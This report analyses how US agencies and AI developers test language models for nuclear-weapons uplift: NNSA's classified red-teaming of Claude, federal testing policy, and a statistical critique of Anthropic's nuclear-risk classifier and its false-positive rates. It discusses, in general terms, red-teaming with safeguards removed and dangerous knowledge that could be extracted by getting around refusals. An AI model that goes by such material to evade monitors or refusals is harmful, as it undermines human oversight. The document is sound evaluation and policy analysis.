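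Allison and Herzog worry mainly about detection. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have long concentrated on the production of nuclear material, because it usually needs large facilities or leaves observable traces. The final work on a weapon can be done in small laboratories and is much harder to see. AI and other commercial technologies could make a secret programme smaller and easier to hide. These technologies improve steadily because companies profit from them, whereas governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after crises, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

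The two political scientists express this as an index:

RAI(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

RAI stands for Relative Advantage Index. *P* is a state's ability to evade detection at time *t*, and *D* is everyone else's ability to detect it. Allison and Herzog start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30, which favours the detectors. If it rises above zero, a secret programme is more likely to succeed than to be caught, and more governments may be tempted to start one.

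Allison and Herzog did not measure these numbers but chose them to reflect a general view that detection is ahead. They present the index as a way of organising the argument rather than a forecast. The result depends heavily on unknown growth rates. If *D* stayed at 50, *P* would overtake it in about 2.6 years if *P* doubled every two years, or 6.6 years if it doubled every five.

Allison and Herzog cite a serious objection to the idea that states will benefit quickly. The political scientist Montgomery suggests that governments may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did in the past because of complexity, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is different because it is a general-purpose commercial product, so most countries will already have people who are good at using it. They point to Ukraine, where drone-racing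 hobbyists became the core of a military drone force. This shows that civilian skill can transfer quickly to a war effort, but a secret nuclear programme gets much slower and more expensive feedback on its mistakes than a drone pilot, who learns from each crash within seconds.

A developer could test whether a model speeds up a competent technical team, which is what Anthropic's higher threshold was about until 2026. Such a team would already know what is in the textbooks, so the test would have to focus on the specialised problems where public answer keys are least reliable.

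## How do cleared testers examine a model?

Government weapons experts can test models on specialised problems where public answer keys are unreliable, because they know the correct answers and are allowed to discuss them with one another. The best-documented case of cleared staff examining a commercial model for nuclear risk is NNSA's testing of Anthropic's Claude, which began in 2024. Even so, most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few paragraphs by Anthropic and some statements to journalists.

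### NNSA's tests of Claude

Accounts of when the work began differ by two months. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic dates a "formal partnership" with NNSA to February 2024. Axios reported that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude (trying to draw harmful output from it) since April 2024, and a later Anthropic post also gives April. The most likely explanation is that the two sides reached an agreement in February and the testers started in April. The first model they tested, Claude 3 Sonnet, came out in March.

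The pilot ran until February 2025 and grew to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accounts of the pilot name only these two models. The Opus 4 card describes the partnership as evaluating "our AI models" but doesn't say whether NNSA had tested Opus 4.

Axios reported in November 2024 that the pilot's schedule would allow NNSA to red-team Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had then been public for almost five months. At least some of that testing therefore came too late to affect the decision to release it, but it could still have helped Anthropic improve its safeguards and prepare for later models.

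The testers worked in a Top Secret computing environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in one. NNSA staff did the red-teaming, but neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published how many people took part, how long they spent or how many questions they asked. Presumably the people who asked the questions also judged the answers, as red-teamers usually do. If so, they knew which model they were judging and could not compare its answers blind with those from a textbook or a human expert.

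NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information, according to the Opus 4 card. After a year of testing, NNSA also supplied a list of warning signs that uncleared staff could read, which Anthropic used to build a classifier for spotting worrying conversations. Anthropic does not publish the test results. It told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests, but it could share only what NNSA had released to it.

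Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological tests itself, so its knowledge of the risk depended heavily on its partnership with NNSA. That was reasonable for nuclear weapons but harder to justify for radiological ones, where uncleared specialists could have graded most of the answers. It also left Anthropic with no results of its own to rely on if the partnership ended.

### Why the model goes to the secrets

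Anthropic could have kept Claude on its own servers and let NNSA's experts log in like other customers. The trouble with this becomes clear if one follows a single conversation:

1. A weapons designer types a question about a step that matters. The choice of question may itself be classified, and it is now on servers run by uncleared engineers.
2. Claude answers. If the answer is correct and not already public, it may be Restricted Data, and the company's logs and backups now contain it.
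3. The designer asks about one part of the answer and ignores the rest. Anyone who reads the log can guess which part was right. Livermore's managers made their staff communicate in writing to avoid this kind of leak, but here the writing itself would leak.
4. The designer records a grade. If uncleared staff can see it, the designer has confirmed a secret to them.

It is much easier to copy the model's weights into a government system than to approve the company's data centre for classified work. If the tests ran in the company's data centre, every engineer with access would need a clearance and a reason to see the material, and the company would have to protect every copy of the logs. When the tests run on a government system, the questions, answers and grades stay there, and only a summary that reviewers have approved is released.

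This requires the company to let a copy of its model, its most valuable property, run on systems it can't monitor. For the NNSA pilot, Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic couldn't read the full transcripts, which made it hard to tell whether the testers were prompting Claude badly, or to try to reproduce a surprising answer.

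The government needs computers that are powerful enough to run the model and approved to handle the secrets involved. It also needs people who understand nuclear weapons and know how to get the best results from a language model. Few people have both skills. A weapons designer who asks one short question and gives up may underestimate what the model can do.

A system approved for Top Secret information is not automatically approved for Restricted Data, and it is unclear from the accounts of the pilot whether the testers could enter any. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, also built with Amazon Web Services. Such a system could hold both a model and the answers needed to grade it. But NNSA presented it as a milestone in modernising its computing, and it may be unrelated to testing models.

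Classified systems are cut off from the public internet, so a model tested inside one can't search the web as it could for an ordinary user. The best scores on OpenAI's nuclear questions in February 2025 came from a system that did search the web. An isolated test may therefore underestimate what a member of the public could get from the same model, unless the testers first load a large library of open literature onto the system.

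### What expert testers can measure

In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic distinguishes between "rule-out" evaluations, which aim to show that a model is below a danger threshold, and "rule-in" evaluations, which aim to show that it has crossed one. Rule-in evaluations are harder because they usually require trials that measure how much the model helps people.

Red-teaming by weapons experts is better at ruling out danger than confirming it. The experts know which questions matter, so if they can't get useful help from a model, a novice probably can't either. If they do get useful help, the result is harder to interpret, because they already knew what to ask, unlike the Livermore newcomers. Experts could also miss a model's value as a tutor, which a novice might notice only after months of using it.

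How much reassurance a clean result gives depends on how hard the testers looked. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer in a fraction *q* of relevant conversations, and that the testers hold *n* independent conversations. Then:

P(testers see no dangerous answer) = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each conversation has a 1% chance of revealing a problem, testers who hold 100 conversations have a 37% chance of missing it. With 500 conversations, the chance of missing it is below 1%. If a report of "no serious concerns" doesn't give the number of conversations, outsiders can't tell how likely the testers were to miss a problem.

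The Opus 4 card also gives a fuller account of a biological trial. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed.

| | Biological trial of Opus 4 | NNSA's tests of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| People using the model | 8 to 10 in each group | NNSA staff, number unpublished |
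| Baseline | A group with basic internet resources, which averaged 25% | Unpublished |
| Graders | The consultancy Deloitte, with a detailed rubric | Probably NNSA staff; method unpublished |
| Threshold | Acceptable if scores rise no more than 2.8 times; significant extra risk at 5 times | Unpublished |
| Result | Average of 63% with Opus 4, or 2.53 times the baseline | Unpublished |

Anthropic published these figures, so anyone can check how much they prove. If Anthropic's ±13 points for each average describes the spread between participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.6 to 3.4. That range includes the acceptable limit of 2.8, so the trial couldn't show whether Opus 4 was above or below it. Anthropic also considered the result too close to rule out the danger, and released the model with stronger safeguards.

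The figures also show that no model could have reached the fivefold threshold, because the baseline group averaged 25% and a perfect score is only four times that. Anthropic's alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if that meant a gain of 80 percentage points. Outsiders could not find a flaw like this in NNSA's tests, if there is one.

NNSA's experts know the classified answers, so they should make few of the grading mistakes that can hide uplift. But to calculate uplift, they would also need a baseline.

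NNSA may have a good baseline that it can't discuss, either from a secret control group or from classified studies of what foreign weapons programmes achieved with open sources. But NNSA and Anthropic could probably have published how many testers took part, how long they worked and whether there was a control group, because those facts would reveal nothing about how a weapon works.

It is also unclear whether NNSA's testers received a version of Claude without safeguards. Axios describes the exercise as making sure the model "wasn't sharing" dangerous information, which suggests the testers were at least partly checking its refusals. If so, they may have missed dangerous knowledge that the model withheld but that someone could extract by getting around the refusals or stealing the weights.

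### The 2024 memorandum

On October 24, 2024, President Biden ordered the government to set up a permanent version of the testing that NNSA was trying out with Claude. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided AI model testing between agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous behaviour. The memorandum explicitly excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work and assigned it to the Department of Energy.

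The Department was to act mainly through NNSA and "seek to develop" a way to test models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. The White House wanted facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests using Restricted Data and secret information about threats. NNSA was to write automated tests, update them regularly, and build an interface for people to red-team a model.

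An automated test with a secret answer key lets NNSA ask every new model the same questions and see how the scores change. Human testers can follow up on an interesting answer and adapt when a model behaves unexpectedly, but their results are harder to compare across models.

NNSA also had to develop the "technical and legal tooling" for securely moving the government's own models, companies' private models and open-weight models into its facilities. Open-weight models should be the easiest to test because NNSA can download them without the developer's cooperation. It could even test a model from a foreign company that would refuse to work with American weapons experts.

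The memorandum set three deadlines:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | Seek to develop the ability to test models |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | Use it to complete initial evaluations of a frontier model |
| July 21, 2025 (270 days), then at least yearly | Send the President an assessment |

NNSA had 30 days to complete an initial evaluation, but the period began only when the model was available to it "at an appropriate classification level". Time spent negotiating with a company, copying the weights and approving the system did not count, so NNSA could meet the deadline even if the public had already been using the model for months.

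The evaluations had to cover the model without major changes and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that could improve its performance. This would help NNSA estimate what a capable adversary could do with stolen or openly released weights. If the testers fine-tuned a copy on Restricted Data, that copy could contain secrets and would have to stay inside the classified system.

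In the yearly assessment, the Department was to summarise its findings, recommend any corrective action and comment on whether its testing methods were good enough. This could include steps to stop models from disclosing Restricted Data in violation of the Atomic Energy Act. The White House had therefore already considered Zhang and Henderson's concern that a chatbot could produce legally secret information.

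The White House also directed agencies to share their findings with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency decided that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. But the memorandum set no level of nuclear risk at which a developer had to change or withhold a model, and companies took part voluntarily.

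All three deadlines fell after Biden left office. President Trump, on his first day, revoked the executive order behind the memorandum. It is unclear whether the Department met the deadlines or whether the nuclear provisions still apply. Any assessments would have gone to the President, so outsiders might not have seen them.

The testing continued after the change of government, though Axios had wondered whether partnerships like this one would. Anthropic described the work with NNSA as ongoing in May 2025 and again that August, after the last of the initial deadlines. The pilot had begun before the memorandum, so its continuation does not show that NNSA built the larger system Biden had ordered.

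### TRAINS and the other developers

A month after the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to bring the government's experts together. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, announced it in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, which lists radiological and nuclear security first among the taskforce's subjects. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy brought ten of its national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest, according to PNNL (2024).

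The members were to develop tests together and hold joint red-teaming exercises. Working together could help with the shortage of people who understand both weapons and language models, since a weapons laboratory could supply weapons experts and the institute could supply language model experts. These experts would still need clearances and a classified place to work on nuclear questions.

TRAINS is the part of the 2024 system that most clearly still exists. The Commerce Secretary re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and CAISI kept the taskforce going. By May 2026, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST's update does not describe any nuclear-related tests of AI models by the taskforce.

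NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with three other developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test the companies' models before release and support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so evaluators can measure a model's knowledge as well as its refusals.

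The agreement with xAI could fill a gap, since the company had said in 2025 that it did not test for nuclear or radiological risks. But an agreement that permits classified testing doesn't guarantee a nuclear test. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but NIST doesn't break them down by subject. The 2024 memorandum had assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy, so CAISI's total may include no nuclear tests.

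OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the institute in August 2024. Four months later, OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive nuclear evaluation would require the Department of Energy, which suggests that the agreement had not been enough to arrange one. Developers are also cooperating without classified information through the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, which aims to build a shared understanding of how people might misuse models in this area and how to test for it. The workstream could help companies ask NNSA for comparable tests, but it can't supply the classified answers.

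### The break with Anthropic in 2026

In late February 2026, a dispute over military use of Claude put NNSA's partnership with Anthropic at risk. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to operate weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose. According to a Washington Post account cited by Salem, one case they argued about was whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States.

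When Anthropic refused to give way, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, with six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" and announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with it. Taken literally, this ban would have applied to Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military and had helped prepare Claude for government use.

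The order affected the Department of Energy directly. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reported that Claude was available at Lawrence Berkeley and throughout Lawrence Livermore, which ran the Nth Country Experiment. The government also ended an agreement that had made Claude available across all three branches. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

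That is the Department's latest known statement about its relationship with Anthropic, and it doesn't settle whether the nuclear tests continued. A tester who runs Claude on a government computer is using Anthropic's technology, so the order's wording seems to cover testing. But the Department could have treated safety testing as an exception, or finished a round of tests during the phase-out, which was due to end in late August. Nobody has publicly confirmed whether the testing stopped or continued.

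Anthropic's later system cards don't show whether NNSA had withdrawn either. The contents list of the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview was the first to limit the weapons thresholds to chemical and biological weapons, as Anthropic's new scaling policy does. Anthropic adopted that policy in the same month as the dispute, but the change isn't evidence of a withdrawal by NNSA.

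The new policy makes it less clear what Anthropic would do with a worrying result from NNSA. GovAI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promises to maintain certain protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. The policy has no nuclear threshold, so no such promise applies to NNSA's findings, though they could still matter under Anthropic's legal compliance framework.

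If the tests did stop, the government stopped them for a reason unrelated to nuclear risk. The public could still use Claude, and Trump's order did not change the chance that it would help someone with a nuclear weapon. Whatever the government's reasons for refusing to buy a product, they don't justify knowing less about its dangers. The 2024 memorandum had treated an agency's tests of whether to buy a model separately from tests of its risk to the public.

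The partnership was vulnerable because Anthropic supplied its models voluntarily and NNSA had no duty to test them. Congress could reduce the problem by funding NNSA and requiring it to test widely used models, whether or not the government buys them. NNSA would still need companies to hand over their private models, but a dispute over a military contract would no longer be enough to end the tests.

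Relations had not fully recovered by the summer. In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, and Anthropic was contesting its designation, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But in August, the White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about a new government testing programme.

### The 2026 testing framework

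Trump had ordered the new programme by executive order that June. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on August 3 that the administration had settled the details of the programme, which would use voluntary cybersecurity tests to measure how well the most advanced American models can hack. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The official who announced the tests did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results.

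The White House would not disclose what its AI testing framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The unpublished text could include tests of AI help with nuclear weapons, but nothing officials have said suggests that it does.

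The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, has a key role in the programme. Its expertise is very different from that of the similarly named NNSA. The 2024 memorandum had given the NSA classified tests of hacking, which fit its skills, and left tests on nuclear topics to NNSA. The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

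A model that is good at hacking could threaten nuclear security by helping someone attack the computers at a nuclear site. NSA testers could measure part of that risk without knowing how a weapon works. Their results would provide little evidence about whether the same model could help design a weapon.

Much of the difficulty in any classified test is persuading a company to supply a model, moving the weights securely and running them on an approved system. If companies supply models to the NSA under the framework, NNSA might be able to test the same models with less delay. It would need the companies' permission, a system approved for Restricted Data and its own testers. The memorandum had told NNSA to work closely with the NSA, but there is no public sign that the 2026 programme includes such an arrangement.

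## How can secret expertise shape a safeguard that uncleared staff build?

NNSA's experts can't tell an AI company which of a model's answers are correct, but they can describe the kinds of conversation that would worry them. In August 2025, NNSA and Anthropic announced a safeguard based on such a description. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the safeguard as a classifier, an automated system that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. The company's own staff built it using a list that NNSA wrote for them.

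### From secret judgement to a shareable list

NNSA drew on its year of red-teaming Claude to write a list of what Anthropic calls "nuclear risk indicators", meant to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could read. The announcement doesn't include the indicators, so they may be controlled information.

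A doctor can do something similar for a receptionist by writing down which symptoms mean a caller needs urgent help. The receptionist can follow the list without knowing medicine, but can't tell whether the doctor has left something out.

NNSA had to leave anything that would reveal a secret off its list of indicators. If only a classified fact separates a harmless question from a similar but worrying one, NNSA can write either a broad indicator that covers both or a narrow one that covers neither. The broad indicator will make the classifier flag some innocent students, and the narrow one will make it miss some of the people it is meant to catch. Outsiders can't tell how often NNSA faced this choice or what it chose.

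### Testing without secrets or user data

To test a classifier, someone needs a set of conversations with known labels. Anthropic had real conversations but wanted to protect its users' privacy, and NNSA had its own red-teaming records but needed to keep some of that information classified. Anthropic describes bridging this gap as harder than the technical work. The partners solved the problem with synthetic prompts, which are invented messages of the kind a user might type:

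1. NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate a much larger set, some concerning and some benign. The set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
3. Anthropic ran the classifier on the prompts and sent the results to NNSA.
4. NNSA checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels and gave feedback.
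5. Anthropic refined the classifier, and the partners repeated the cycle.

NNSA could confirm these labels because they apply to conversations, not to facts about weapons. If an expert agrees that a prompt is concerning, uncleared staff learn that the subject worries the government, but not whether any particular answer is true.

Labels can still reveal something, and they reveal most when the staff can't guess them in advance. In information theory, if someone expects a label with probability *p*, learning it provides on average:

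information = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits

A label gives the staff one bit of information if they could only guess at the answer (*p* = 0.5), but about 0.29 bits if they were already 95% sure of it. NNSA can therefore safely label the obvious cases, but the engineers learn little from them. They would learn more from borderline cases, but a few hundred expert verdicts on those might start to reveal where the secrets are, which is the danger that the Department of Energy's rule on compilation addresses. According to Anthropic, the synthetic prompts were "clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges", so the partners seem to have mostly chosen the safer, less informative cases.

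The procedure has two weaknesses as a test. NNSA supplied both the indicators behind the classifier and the examples behind the test prompts. If its experts had overlooked a type of worrying conversation, it would probably be missing from both, and the classifier would still score well. Anthropic also revised the classifier between rounds, and its announcement doesn't make clear whether the final scores came from new prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the scores would overstate how well the classifier handles new conversations.

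### What the results imply

Anthropic published three results. The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The remaining 5.2% of concerning prompts were misses. (Axios first reported these errors the wrong way round, as benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its story.)

Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the percentages are enough to work it out approximately. The figures in the rest of this discussion of the test are calculations, not reported results. Let *c* be the share of prompts that were concerning. Since the classifier got every benign prompt right:

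0.948*c* + (1 − *c*) = 0.962

*c* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning, though the true share could be from about 71% to 75% because the published percentages are rounded. In a set of 300, that makes about 219 concerning prompts and only about 80 benign ones. The classifier missed about 11 of the concerning prompts.

The classifier flagged none of the 80 benign prompts, but at 95% confidence its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. If it wrongly flags a fraction *f* of all benign conversations like those in the test, the chance that it flags none of 80 is (1 − *f*)⁸⁰, which is 5% when *f* is about 3.7%. By a similar calculation, the true detection rate is probably between 91% and 97%.

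A false-positive rate of 3.7% would be tolerable if most nuclear conversations were concerning, as they were in the test. Among real users they are presumably rare. When a share *π* of conversations is concerning and the classifier detects a fraction *d* of those, the share of flags that are correct is:

P(concerning, given a flag) = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Assume, purely for illustration, that one nuclear-related conversation in 1,000 is concerning. Out of 100,000 such conversations, 100 are then concerning, and the classifier catches about 95 of them. The number of harmless conversations it also flags depends on a rate that the test hardly pins down:

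| True false-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are concerning |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 3,700 | 2.5% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 90% |

All four rates are compatible with Anthropic's result. In the worst case, a reviewer would read about 40 flagged conversations to find one that mattered, while in the best case nine in ten flags would be justified.

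The headline accuracy of 96% doesn't help to choose between these cases, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A classifier that called every conversation benign would be right 99.9% of the time in the assumed traffic, but only 27% of the time in Anthropic's test.

Anthropic took the absence of false positives as a sign that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. That is too much to conclude from about 80 prompts. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1% would require testing about 3,000 benign prompts and finding no false positives. Anthropic could easily generate that many, and labeling an ordinary question about nuclear medicine shouldn't require a weapons expert.

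### Real conversations

By the time of the announcement, Anthropic had begun running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. Anthropic described real conversations as "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

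The test could not have predicted this, because its limit of 3.7% applies only to benign conversations like the ones tested, and conversations about a crisis may be quite different. Such errors also come in bursts, because thousands of people read the same news on the same day, so a rate measured in a quiet month would be too low for a month with a crisis.

Anthropic's system corrected the mistake in a second step, which summarises several flagged conversations and reviews them together. This gave it more context than a single exchange, and it identified the conversations as harmless discussions of current events.

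Suppose a second step reviews the flags in the worst row of the table, about 95 correct and 3,700 false, and clears 99% of the false flags but also 5% of the correct ones. That would leave 90 correct flags and 37 false ones, raising the share that are concerning from 2.5% to about 71%. The review can't recover the five concerning conversations that the classifier never flagged, so two-stage systems work best when the first stage flags generously. Anthropic's classifier, with no false flags and 5.2% misses in the test, may have been set to flag a little too sparingly for that purpose.

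Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of its own red-teamers were sending Claude as part of their routine work. The red-teamers didn't know the classifier was running, so they couldn't have adjusted their prompts to suit it, which makes this better evidence than a staged demonstration. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they sent or how many the classifier missed, and people trying to write alarming prompts may write more obvious ones than a real weapon-maker would.

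Anthropic's announcement gives no rates for the live system, and some would be hard to measure. To estimate how many concerning conversations the classifier misses, someone would have to read a large random sample of those it didn't flag. Anthropic's staff could do this but might miss subtle cases that NNSA's experts would recognise, while using those experts would mean letting them read private conversations. The test avoided this problem by using synthetic prompts instead of real conversations.

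### A good classifier is not a measure of danger

The test measured how well the classifier agreed with labels that NNSA had confirmed. It could not measure uplift, because nobody in it tried to accomplish anything with Claude. The classifier would still detect 94.8% of the same concerning prompts if it were attached to a much weaker model, or to one that answered every question with nonsense.

The classifier could reduce uplift if Anthropic acted on the flags. Anthropic describes the deployed system as monitoring traffic, while *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) describes an approach that would block concerning conversations and let educational ones through. Blocking a conversation keeps the user from getting an answer, whereas a reviewer who reads a flagged conversation the next day can close the account only after the user has seen what the model wrote. Even with blocking,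 measuring the reduction in uplift would require a trial comparing people who have Claude with the classifier to people who have it without.

A developer can install a safeguard before measuring uplift, but it needs some idea of the danger to decide how strict the safeguard should be. Inconveniencing thousands of nuclear engineering students to catch one would-be bomb-maker is easy to defend if the model can give a great deal of help, but hard to justify if it can give very little.

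Anthropic has explained this reasoning publicly for hacking. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it reports that the model's hacking skills had increased and that it therefore chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1's safeguards, knowing they would block some benign work. Readers can judge whether they agree by comparing the model's scores on hacking tests with the strictness of the filters. For nuclear weapons, NNSA keeps the corresponding scores secret, so Anthropic can't show the public why it chose a given level of strictness, though it may know from NNSA's guidance how strict to be.

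### Can a model reveal secrets it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon "a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and a classifier that guards them is pointless.

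Her premise is probably right, at least for the most closely held secrets. Anthropic lists the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 as public web pages, non-public data from third parties and paid contractors, conversations that users had agreed to share, and material generated inside the company. None of these is a likely source of classified weapon designs. Some secrets may have leaked onto the web, but a model would have learned them mixed in with errors and made-up details.

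The conclusion follows only if the danger lies in repeating secrets. Anthropic describes a broader concern, whether models can give users "dangerous technical knowledge", and points out that reactors and weapons rely on the same physics. A model that has never seen anything classified could still be dangerous by finding, combining and explaining open material, which is how the three physicists at Livermore produced their design.

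The claim that a model is "only as good as its training data" is also less true of recent models than it may once have been. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 improved at novel mathematical and scientific reasoning, which means reaching conclusions that its training data did not state.

But this reply shows only that help from open material is possible. The Livermore physicists were exceptionally able, and a novice could not tell which parts of a model's answer to trust. The classifier's scores don't measure uplift, so they can't show whether today's models help enough for this to matter. NNSA's willingness to write the indicators is slight evidence that its experts saw something worth watching for, though a cautious agency might have written them even for a model it considered harmless.

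Khlaaf also overlooks that the classifier can help identify people who repeatedly ask a chatbot for help with a nuclear weapon, which is useful even if the chatbot's answers are worthless.

The objection is weakest for radiological weapons, where a model could have learned most of the relevant information from ordinary textbooks. It is unclear whether the classifier covers them. Salem mentions dirty bombs when describing the tool, but Anthropic describes indicators of nuclear weapons development and reports no separate results for radiological prompts. An uncleared specialist in radiation protection could write many of the missing indicators and label the test prompts without NNSA's help. Anthropic seems to want such specialists. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it was advertising for an enforcement analyst for "Radiological & Nuclear Harms".

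### Keeping it up to date and passing it on

Anthropic planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. The software may well be easy to copy, since classifiers of this kind are common. The indicators and the expert check of the labels are harder to copy, and NNSA would have to approve the indicators for each new group of readers. Each company would also need to test the classifier again on its own traffic, because a company whose users are mostly engineers would see different false positives from one whose users are mostly schoolchildren.

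The same dependence affects Anthropic. A written list is more durable than a partnership, because the company's staff can keep using what they have learned after meetings with NNSA stop. But models and users change, and each substantial revision of the classifier requires new prompts and someone qualified to check their labels. Salem reported that the Department of Energy began reviewing its work with Anthropic in March 2026. The existing classifier remained as accurate as before, but the review meant that Anthropic might have to revise it without the only people who could say whether the revision was right.

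## Can outsiders check a result they are not allowed to see?

OpenAI tested o1 on public questions and explained what it could not test. NNSA tested earlier versions of Claude and kept the results secret, and xAI did no nuclear testing. None of the companies' cards for o1, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 reports that the model would give serious help with a nuclear weapon, but because the testing differed so much, this does not show that the three are about equally safe.

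### "No concern found" and "nothing reported"

A finding of "no concern" is only as good as the search behind it. If no finding is published, that could mean that nobody looked, that testers found nothing, or that they found something and could not say so. The public documents on NNSA's tests of Claude don't contain even a one-line verdict.

A lack of reported failures is weak evidence that safeguards work, as a failure in Anthropic's biological safeguards shows. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons, but the filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outsiders learned this only when the company reported it in August 2026.

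What silence means also depends on what the tester usually publishes. Suppose readers think there is a 10% chance that a new model could give real help with a weapon, and that a secret test would raise a concern about 80% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, they should then revise the 10% as follows:

| What the agency publishes | What readers hear about this model | Chance that it is dangerous |
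|---|---|---|
| Reassuring verdicts only | "No concern found" | 2% |
| Nothing about any model | Nothing | 10% |
| Reassuring verdicts only, and it tests half of all models | Nothing | 16% |
| Reassuring verdicts only, and readers know it tested this one | Nothing | 64% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why an agency might refuse to publish even favorable results. Once it has publicly cleared a few models, outsiders will take its silence about the next one as a warning. The Department of Energy's advice about selective "no comment" replies rests on the same reasoning. An agency can avoid this problem by never commenting on any model, but then outsiders learn nothing from its silence.

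### The argument over withholding

After Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier, Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, called on AI companies to describe in more detail the risk they are worried about. Stephenson also warned that classification requires a lot of trust in the people who decide the criteria.

Companies could easily answer the complaint about vagueness. Anthropic could say, without explaining how any weapon works, whether it mainly fears an amateur, a well-funded group or a government, and whether it expects a model to help most with material or with design. The Office of Technology Assessment published distinctions like these in 1977. Anthropic gave part of this information in its thresholds until it removed nuclear weapons from them in February 2026.

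Trust is a harder problem, because nobody outside NNSA is in a position to notice a blind spot that its experts share.

Tech Policy Press made a similar complaint about Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the government's classified tests of AI hacking ability. It compared the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually review. The comparison works better for criteria than for records, because a full record of testing an AI on nuclear weapons, unlike drug trial data, could help someone build a weapon.

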